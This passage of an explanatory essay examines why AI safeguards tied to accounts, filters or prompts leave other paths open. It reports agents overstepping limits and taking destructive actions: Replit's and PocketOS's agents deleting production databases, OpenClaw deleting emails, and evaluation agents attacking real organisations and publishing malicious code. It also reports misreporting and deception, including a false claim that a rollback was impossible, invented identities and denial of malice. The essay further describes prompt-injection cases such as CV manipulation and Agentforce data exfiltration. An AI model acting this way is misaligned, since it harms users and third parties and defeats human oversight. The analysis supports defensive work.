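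The first two figures don't prove that attackers were avoiding the second factor, because the older protocols are also easy to automate and many of the accounts under attack had no second factor. The 67% is more useful for judging the remedy, but organisations that close old protocols probably take other precautions too, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that the organisations should have worked on a better second factor next.

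From October 2022 Microsoft turned off password-only login for most of the older protocols in its hosted mail service, and by early 2023 customers could no longer turn it back on. The protocols still worked with a newer login method that can require a second factor. Microsoft made an exception for organisations that still used password-only login to send mail, as many printers, scanners and older programs did. Microsoft therefore removed several unguarded paths from P but knowingly left one, so the condition P ⊆ G still did not hold.

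Even with those paths closed, a second factor was not enough. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's threat report stole login tokens for Microsoft's mail service by abusing legitimate sign-in methods, and took mail records from at least eight organisations. In this type of attack, the victim completes a real login, including any second factor, and the attacker gets the resulting token, which gives access to the victim's account.

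In the mail case, Microsoft's servers recorded logins through the older protocols, so the company could count the attacks on the unguarded path, show customers the figures and judge when to close it. In the human-feedback gap at Anthropic, the setting that removed the classifiers also removed the records that would have shown how much traffic bypassed them. An organisation that has to exempt a path from a check can still log the traffic on it.

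### Model weights and the path without an account

In all of these cases, a company receives the request, even if it misjudges who sent it. That changes once a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are public, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can then run the model. The developer doesn't see the requests people make to their own copies, so it has no account to ban and no traffic to classify or limit. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights, so copies keep that protection, but anyone with a copy can weaken the protection by training the model further.

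Many people use published models through a hosting company, which can ban their accounts. A banned customer can switch to another host, or rent hardware and run the model directly. The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps some people out, but a well-funded attacker can afford it more easily than a student can.

Developers that keep their weights private have to protect the weights as well as the service, because a thief would have the model without any of the service's controls. When Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025, it paired a deployment standard with a security standard that covers the weights. In August 2026, thezvi criticised the company for still treating attacks by nation states as out of scope for that protection.

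Developers can also use ordinary accounts to copy much of a model's ability, though more slowly. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic calls this a "distillation attack" when a developer does it systematically and without permission, by getting around controls such as its regional restrictions. The new model may have some of the original's dangerous abilities and none of its safeguards. In the case of the contractors' API key, thezvi worried most about distillation, far more than about biological weapons. If account controls fail for long enough, the developer can end up with a model it can use without an account. Anthropic can stop further copying by banning the accounts it finds, but the developer keeps the outputs it has already collected.

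## Safeguards tied to prompts and instructions

Account controls depend on who sends a request, while filters and prompt rules depend on the text that reaches the model. A *filter* checks text for signs of a dangerous request or a planted instruction and blocks what it recognises. Some filters look for fixed phrases, and others are classifiers trained on examples. A *prompt rule* is a sentence in the text, such as "never delete anything without asking me", that a developer puts in the system prompt or a user types partway through a conversation. A filter runs outside the model, so it can block a message regardless of how the model would have responded, whereas a prompt rule works only if the model follows it.

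### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and repeatedly predicts the next token. The sequence includes the developer's rules, the user's request, and any web pages or tool outputs. Developers put markers between these parts, and training teaches models to treat them differently, but nothing in the mechanism forces a model to take one part as a command and another as information. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly contrasts this with an operating system, where the hardware enforces the boundary between the system's core and ordinary programs.

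Prompt injection follows from this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. The candidate needs no account on the system because the recruiter's account sends the request, and every check on that account can pass.

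David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix his compiler by giving it a separate capability for each job, because the compiler's code determined which job it was doing. A model has no fixed point at which it switches from serving the recruiter to reading the candidate's text. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can get the model to use any of its tools, so the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to them. If the model only scores CVs, the worst case is a bad hire, but an attacker could do much more harm through a model that can also send email and delete files.

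### Many wordings and many ways in

The simplest filter is a block list of phrases that attackers are known to use. David C warns against relying on one, because there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same weakness in block lists generally, but it is worse here because a list of forbidden sentences, unlike a list of forbidden network services, can't be complete even on the day it is written. A permit list would be safer, but people use language models because they can type anything. A trained classifier does better than a list because it can recognise wordings it hasn't seen before, but its designers still have to decide how much harmless text they are willing to block.

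Text also reaches an agent by routes that a filter on the chat box does not check. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible source of malicious instructions for an agent that uses a browser. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds the agent's long-term memory, tool descriptions, and messages from other agents.

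Chu divides an agent into seven layers and offers a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. This is nearly true by definition, since a filter can't judge text that it never receives. Chu's count of the gaps is more informative. The survey sorted 116 papers by layer and by how long an attack takes to unfold, which gives 28 combinations. Seven of these had no published defense, and researchers had documented attacks in three of the seven. (Chu did the sorting alone, so another reader might get slightly different numbers.)

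Filters struggle with slow attacks because the text may arrive long before it does any harm. O'Reilly recounts that in September 2025 researchers at the security company Noma disclosed such a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. Text that a stranger entered in a company's public web form sat in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process that record. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions as well as the employee's, and sent customer data to an outside server. Salesforce had a list of trusted destinations, but it still included a domain that had expired. Users had no reason to complain about the extra entry, and the researchers had registered the domain for about five dollars.

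### How well filters do in tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The defenses included prompt rules, trained models and filters, and combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be the majority in practice.

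The best classifiers have done far better on a different task, blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the company's system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

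The version Anthropic described in January 2026 works in two stages. A check that uses little computation screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity, and a more powerful classifier examines suspicious exchanges, reading the question and answer together. This adds about 1% to the computation required. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break it and found one high-risk vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind these results, defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would give. No tester found one. Some disguises used in jailbreaks also made the model less useful to the attacker, cutting its score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as little as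 32%.

One group of researchers broke nearly every defense it tested, while Anthropic's classifier held up well. Part of the reason is probably that Anthropic tuned its system over several rounds of attack, while many of the defenses in the other study had faced only fixed lists of known attacks. The tasks also differ. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can judge the content alone. It can also read the answer, which is what the safeguard is meant to prevent, so on the traffic where it runs, it is close to being an action safeguard.

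An instruction to delete a file, by contrast, is proper if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a stranger's email, even when the words are identical. Whether to block it depends on who has authority over the file, which the wording doesn't reveal. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that got past filters weren't obviously harmful, so a filter could have caught them only by blocking a lot of ordinary text too. The good results on weapons therefore don't show that a filter can protect a database.

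Agents have nevertheless become much harder to hijack. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the earlier Opus 4.8. These are excellent results, but they don't prove that injection has stopped working. If the true success rate were 2% per scenario, 129 independent scenarios would produce no successes about 7% of the time. Real attackers can also keep looking for scenarios the testers didn't think of. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

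### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers had a similar problem with databases. Programs send commands to most databases in SQL, a language that uses apostrophes to mark where a piece of text begins and ends. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever surname they type into a ready-made command. If a customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the text early, and the database treats the rest of the name as part of the command, which produces an error message. Someone who chooses the text deliberately may be able to make the database run a command of their own, an attack called SQL injection.

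One defense is a filter in front of the website that rejects suspicious characters and words. Like any block list, it may reject legitimate input, such as the name O'Brien, and it will miss attacks that its designers didn't anticipate.

The better defense is the parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the surname for the gap separately. The database treats whatever arrives for the gap as a value and never as a command, so nobody has to recognise an attack. The separation happens where the command runs, so it holds whether the surname came from a web form, a phone app or an imported file. But every query has to be parameterized, because if a programmer elsewhere in the website builds a command by pasting input into it, that command is still open to attack.

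According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. That history made it an encouraging comparison for anyone worried about prompt injection. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C now thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure.

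A parameterized query has a placeholder for data, and the database doesn't run what fills it as a command. A prompt has no equivalent. A developer can label a document as data, and David C notes research by Microsoft in which such labels made injection harder. But the label is more text in the same sequence, and the model may or may not act on it.

Christodorescu and colleagues point to a second difference, which would remain even if someone built the gap. A surname never needs to be a command, but an agent often has to follow instructions that it finds in its material. An agent that ignored every suggestion in what it read would be safe from injection but not very useful. For example, an agent learns to use a tool by following the tool's documentation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarize an issue in a software project. The agent finds that the issue depends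 on another one and decides to summarize both, which is what the user would want.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to web browsers, which constantly download and run other people's code. Browsers manage it by tracking where each script came from and restricting what it can reach. Agents don't yet have a dependable way to do either. A model can't separate instructions from data through its own reading of the text, but the SQL approach of enforcing that separation in ordinary software does carry over. Some newer agent designs keep untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions.

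### Replit's code freeze

Prompt rules can also fail when nobody is attacking. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs the code. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing was supposed to change. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

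The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent's development sessions also used the same database as the live app, so an agent allowed to change test data could delete real data. SaaStr hadn't realised that there was only one database.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, also said it had panicked. That is poor evidence about the cause, since the same agent was wrong about the rollback. Most of the other details come from Lemkin and SaaStr, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central one. In a July 20 post reproduced by NDTV, he wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

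Replit responded by giving each app separate development and production databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default, rather than by writing a firmer rule. It also improved its tools for restoring data and announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. (A copy of Replit's announcement on the news aggregator PulseAugur shows that this later became Plan Mode.) SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

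The separation has since become stricter. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads its data through a read-only copy. If the agent changes the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, the change reaches the production database only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

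This protects the live data from the agent's direct commands, whatever anyone types into the chat. But the agent still writes the app's code, and once the user publishes it, that code runs against the live database, where a bug could delete records. Replit's restriction also applies only to the production database that Replit manages, and some customers connect a database from another company. SaaStr originally wanted a freeze that nobody could override, which is a separate problem because it concerns changes to code as well as to data.

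### The rule that dropped out of an agent's context

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent program running on her home computer. Her instruction, quoted in TechBriefly (2026), was to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

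The arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and explained that the agent had lost her original instruction once it was working on the real inbox. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the lost instruction to compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Yue's real inbox was larger than the test one, and the summary apparently left out her instruction to wait.

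Yue's rule had become absent, in the sense used earlier. It was no longer in the model's input, so the model can't be said to have disobeyed it, and a clearer or more forceful instruction would not have helped. Lemkin's rule looks more like a defeated one, since he had stated it forcefully eleven times, although the published accounts don't establish what text was in the model's input when it deleted the database.

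In both cases, the agent acted through permissions it ordinarily had. OpenClaw could delete mail because its access allowed deletion, and weeks of testing didn't reveal the problem because they tested whether the agent followed the rule while it still had the rule. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to her mail, it could have forgotten her instruction and still deleted nothing. She would have had to delete the mail herself or grant permission after looking at the list, which is roughly what she had asked for.

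### Training models to rank instructions

Some developers train models to rank instructions by their source. In this approach, often called an instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything in a web page or a tool's output. During training, the model learns which source to follow from examples in which they conflict.

People who work on this have a good reply to the argument against channel safeguards. A filter protects only the traffic that someone routes through it, and a system prompt rule reaches only the product that carries it, which is one reason that Anthropic reports some safety results separately for its chat app and its bare programming interface. A trained disposition is in the model's weights. It is there in the chat app, in the coding tool and on a stolen key, and it was presumably still there on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms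 during the months when the classifiers weren't running. A disposition that stops 90% of attacks everywhere is much better than a filter that stops 99% but sees only half of them, even though it would look worse in a test of the filtered channel. (These figures are made up.)

Some of the evidence supports this. In Anthropic's agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor in resisting prompt injection, with gains in coding, computer use and browser use.

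But a disposition that is present in every setting can be stronger in some than in others. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, show this. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which resisted injection typed into a chat better than injection that arrived through tools and outside content. An attacker who can choose the setting will choose a weak one, so an average over settings overstates the protection.

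Training can also fail within a single setting. One of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested was a model trained to resist injected instructions. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a standard test and 96% when the attackers adapted. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that some risk always remains because a rule that a model learns in training holds with a certain probability, which depends on the input and the context. The example of Opus 5 suggests that developers can make the probability of failure very small. Whether it is small enough depends on what the agent can do and how many times an attacker can try.

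Ranking also depends on the harness correctly labeling where each piece of text came from. When the harness compacts a long conversation, a sentence from a web page and a sentence from the user may end up side by side in the same summary. Ranking addresses conflicts between sources, but Lemkin and Yue were each the user, and the agents deleted the data even though no stranger's text was competing with their instructions.

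O'Reilly's article groups ranking with filters and prompt rules because all three are meant to keep the model from being fooled. The grouping is reasonable, but ranking covers considerably more paths than the other two. In the company database example, it would apply to both the chat assistant and the coding agent if they run on the same model, but not to the administrator's click in the web console or to a scheduled program that deletes the database without using a model.

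## How new action paths appear

Someone who connects a scheduling tool to a company's database may only want to clear out old test data. Few people would consider that a security change, but it creates a new path for deleting data.

New paths come from at least six sources:

- somebody connects a new tool to an agent;
- a credential carries more authority than its purpose requires;
- a shared service carries an effect further than its user can see;
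- an old interface stays live after a safer one appears;
- a general ability, such as web access, serves ends that nobody listed;
- several agents share a workspace where one can leave things for another.

New tools are the easiest kind of new action path to notice, because somebody has to install them. In August 2026, Railway, a cloud company that hosts apps and databases, began letting customers connect its agent to Notion, Linear and Sentry, which hold documents, task lists and error reports (Railway, 2026). Customers can also connect their own tool servers. Each connector works only for the person who created it, which sensibly limits who can use the new paths. But a customer's own server can offer any tool, so Railway can't list everything its agent can do. Even a read-only connector can expose the agent to attack, because an error report may contain a prompt injection that a stranger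 typed into the customer's app.

Excess authority is much harder to notice, because nothing happens until somebody uses it. Old interfaces are hard to notice because they work, so the people who depend on them have no reason to mention them. Providers also have good reason to keep them. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, a feature marked for retirement keeps working for a meaningful period, since customers' programs would otherwise break suddenly. Microsoft kept password-only login for outgoing mail for much the same reason.

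### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, describes how the agent then ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service.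 The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface for programs. Railway's system accepted the token for deletion without asking anyone to confirm, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

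PocketOS and its suppliers did have safeguards, and most of them were tied to something other than the deletion.

| Safeguard | Tied to | Why it didn't prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against destructive commands | The text in one agent's prompt | The agent deleted the volume anyway |
| Cursor's guardrails on commands and tool calls | Cursor's harness | They didn't block the request |
| Separate staging and production environments | Credentials that cover only one environment | The token covered the whole account |
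| User review of destructive changes | Railway's own agent | The request came from Cursor's agent |
| 48-hour recovery window | Deletions through Railway's web dashboard | The request came through the API |
| Volume backups | The volume itself | They disappeared along with it |

Crane published the agent's written "confession", which listed the rules it had broken. As with the Replit deletion, an agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence about the cause. But the rule it quoted forbade only destructive commands in *git*, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, was a block list that omitted this action, though the agent had other instructions, such as never to guess, that should have made it hesitate.

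Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab pointed out that customers could also create tokens for a single workspace or project. He wrote that the right scope existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

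Abdelwahab is correct that narrower tokens existed, but it isn't clear that one would have saved the database. Railway's workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, but not what it can do there. Custom domains normally belong to the live service, so the narrowest token for Crane's purpose would probably have covered the production environment, and a program holding it could presumably have deleted the production volume too. Crane needed a token limited to one kind of operation, but the only tokens limited that way were those that outside apps receive when a user approves particular permissions. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem, because its license restricted which directory it could write to, but not for what purpose.

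The recovery window is the most telling safeguard in the table. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced in August that deleted volumes would no longer vanish at once and that customers would have 48 hours to restore them. It mentioned no exceptions, but Railway had attached the window to the dashboard's delete operation, and the API had another operation that deleted volumes without it.

Railway's staff knew this. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API operation and lost a production database. The customer, antjanlaban, asked on Railway's forum whether any copy survived (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). An employee replied that the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard and deleted volumes immediately, and quoted the API documentation saying so. Abdelwahab's description of the operation as "legacy" therefore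 somewhat understates its use, since customers' deployment scripts still relied on it and the documentation still listed it.

If Railway had required a person's approval in the routine that removes a volume, the agent's request would have waited, whichever token it carried and whatever the agent had read. Crane asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message. The text message is the better idea, since an agent can type a name as easily as a person can. A 48-hour hold in the same routine would have kept the data without depending on anyone to read a warning carefully, but it wouldn't have stopped the request, and the service might still have gone down.

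### What PocketOS recovered and what Railway changed

PocketOS got its data back. Crane posted on April 27 that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete.

At least one copy of the data survived, although Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. He had reason to believe this, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the API operation also deleted the records of the backups, so they seemed unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups, but he doesn't specify which copy the recovered data came from. For more than 30 hours Railway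 couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so PocketOS had no plan that relied on those copies.

A week after the deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Railway delayed the deletion of backups as well. The change seems to have worked on the command line too. In August, a customer, meirelon, wrote in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the command line and the API both reported success, but the volume stayed in the list. The customer had been repeatedly trying to delete a volume that Railway's system had already queued for deletion.

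Railway's check covered the deletion of a volume, but customers could still lose the data inside it in other ways. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a volume, and learned from a reply that the grace period covers deletion but not wiping. Another customer, docrocket-mad, had removed the tables inside a database but left the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS recovery, asked for the same help, and was told that this was a different scenario without the same safeguards.

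Railway's tokens have changed less. Abdelwahab wrote that the company would reconsider how it presents the choice, but its documentation still divides ordinary tokens by account, workspace and environment. A token made for domains can therefore still delete a volume, though the owner now has two days to notice.

### Internet access at the AI Security Institute

An API has a finite list of operations, so an engineer could have checked every operation in Railway's API that removes a volume and found the one without a hold. Nobody can do that for web access, because a program on the internet can do anything that any website allows.

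The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what advanced models can do, encountered this in July 2026. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks to find a hidden piece of data. The agents had internet access so they could download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

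AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%, and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are less reliable than they look, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity that one agent kept up, and some later agents built on what it had left behind.

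In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it appears to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the code, invented people to vouch for it, and wrote to the maintainers, the volunteers who decide what goes into the project. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. The attempt failed when a human maintainer refused to merge the code.

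The agents reached the outside world through a connection that AISI had opened on purpose. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox, the isolated computing environment that kept them away from AISI's other systems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found AISI's decision to open the connection the most surprising part of the incident. He was not surprised that agents with hacking tasks, no classifiers and an open network had attacked real targets. AISI says it already closely limited network access in all its other evaluations.

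The sandbox was designed to protect AISI's internal systems, and it did, so it would have passed a test. It wasn't designed to protect strangers on the internet, and the only control protecting them was the wording of the task. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but gave no instructions on how they could use the internet. AISI hadn't thought models with alignment training would need them.

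The maintainer's review was tied to the action. No matter who proposes a change or which account they use, the code enters the project only if someone with the authority to merge it does so. The agent's false identities gave it more ways to request a merge, but not that authority. The review protected only the project's code. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to try to get them or their AI tools to run the code on their own machines, which no maintainer had to approve. One recipient, who was suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people being alert.

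The incident also shows how a shared workspace creates paths. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included directions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. An evaluator's list of everything GPT-5.6 Sol could reach at the start of its run would have been out of date a few hours later.

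AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, three days after the activity began, and stopped the evaluations within about an hour. The institute is now building narrower network controls into its cyber ranges, requiring staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. It will also check that tasks can be solved as intended, because in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. Faulty prompts can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because some did so in runs where they had what they needed.

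### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Unlike AISI, Anthropic did not know that its agents were online. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built.

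The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the network allowed access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models in OpenAI's test environment defeated a barrier, whereas in Anthropic's case there was no barrier, only a sentence in the prompt describing one.

The most serious consequences occurred because the exercise's invented target company had the same name as a real company. Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data.

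In another incident, a shared service spread the effects of an action beyond its intended target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install software, in an attempt to reach the exercise's fictional company. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. Claude hadn't chosen this company and didn't know it existed. A list of the agent's intended targets would have omitted both this company and the other systems that installed the package.

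Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, and no others as severe. The company had first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, but now says that the models were reckless and too ready to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. These explanations can both be true, and the isolation failure is easier to fix than the models' behavior.

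Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. Cyber evaluations should now run without internet access by default, and staff or partners should verify this before each one begins. Anthropic has also added a classifier that can block a tool call before it runs if a model unexpectedly gets online. It asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions ("do not use the internet") instead of statements of fact. An instruction can still fail, but it doesn't give the model a false reason to think that a real company is part of the test.

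### The arithmetic of coverage

These incidents involved organisations with competent security staff, and in each one most of the paths were probably in good order. That turns out to be a weak reassurance. Suppose there are n paths to a consequential action, and that each has a safeguard on it with probability c, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are guarded is then

cⁿ.

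If c is 0.98, the probability that every path is guarded is about 0.82 with 10 paths, 0.36 with 50 and 0.13 with 100. An organisation that guards each of 50 paths very well is therefore more likely than not to have left at least one open. To raise the figure for 50 paths to 0.95, it would have to guard each path with a probability of about 0.999.

The 0.98 is a made-up figure, and it may be too high for AI agents. In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, the best arrangement of controls could check at most 13 of 15 paths, or about 87%.

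Each new path multiplies the probability that every path has a check by c, so that probability falls whenever somebody adds a connector or forgets a token in a file, even if the security team's decisions are no worse than before. Reducing the number of places that need a check raises it. Many programs could delete a volume at Railway, but they used few operations to do it. If two operations remove volumes and each has a hold with probability 0.98, the probability that both have one is 0.96, however many programs call them.

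Treating the paths as independent is only a rough assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. Gaps often share a cause. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from one partner, and OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration at the same partner let its models reach a real website too. In the extreme case, where a single mistake opens every path and happens 2% of the time, the chance that all 50 paths are guarded is 0.98 rather than 0.36. A clean record is then more likely, but the mistake, when it happens, leaves all 50 unguarded.

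Gaps can also be negatively correlated, so that a gap in one path makes gaps in others less likely. If a team has time to guard only 49 of 50 paths and picks the one to leave out at random, each path has a 0.98 probability of being guarded, but the team never guards all 50. The individual probabilities alone therefore allow the probability that every path is guarded to be anywhere from 0 to 0.98.

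The formula also treats all paths alike, so it overstates the chance of full coverage for organisations that know some of their paths very well but miss others. Suppose an organisation has 49 familiar paths, each guarded with probability 0.999, and one unguarded path that nobody has thought of. The average is still about 0.98, but the chance of full coverage is zero. This is closer to the real cases than the version with equal probabilities. PocketOS, for example, thought its token was for domains and didn't know it could delete the company's database.

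The formula estimates the chance that a gap exists, but a gap does no harm until someone or something uses it. Railway's dashboard and API had treated deletion differently for about eight months before Crane's agent sent its request. How long a gap stays harmless depends a good deal on whether people and agents look for another path when one is blocked.

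## When blocked activity moves to another path and when it stops

Someone blocked by a safeguard can give up or look for another way. If they find one that works, the unwanted activity moves from the blocked path to an open one, which is called *displacement*. A bank that makes its cards harder to copy may reduce fraud, or it may only move the fraud online. Criminologists have spent decades measuring how often each outcome occurs, and their results support the argument against channel safeguards less than one might expect.

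### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The consequential action has several paths.
2. The safeguard covers only some of them.
3. It is possible to find an open path.
4. Someone or something looks for one.
5. Switching to it costs less than the action is worth.

Therefore the safeguard changes the route and leaves the outcome as it was.

The conclusion follows if all five premises hold for everyone the safeguard blocks. Usually they hold for some people and not others, so it helps to treat displacement as a matter of degree. Earlier, a safeguard that stopped a share d of the harmful requests it saw, while a share q arrived by other paths, prevented d(1 − q) of the total. Let m be the share of blocked requests that then succeed by another path. The safeguard now prevents

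d(1 − q)(1 − m).

With the same made-up figures (99% for d and 20% for q), this is 79% if nobody switches, about 40% if half do, and zero if they all do. In its pure form, the argument amounts to the claim that m is 1.

The first premise is false for some actions. Code enters an open-source project only when a maintainer merges it, and that requirement stopped the agent in the AI Security Institute's incident. Designers can also make the premise false on purpose by sending every request through one routine. But a check in that routine is an action safeguard, so this doesn't help someone who relies on a filter or a ban.

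A defender might respond to the second premise by adding a channel safeguard to every path. That can work if the list of paths is short and rarely changes, but by the earlier arithmetic, a long list probably still includes an open path.

The objection to the third premise is better. An open path does no harm if nobody who would use it knows about it. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, gives the example of a store well known for selling alcohol to minors. If the police close it, underage drinkers probably won't switch to another store, because most stores refuse them and they may not know which ones don't. Guerette expects offenders who move at all to choose places and methods close to those they already know. In computing, though, providers publish instructions for their interfaces. Railway's public documentation described the operation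 that deleted volumes immediately.

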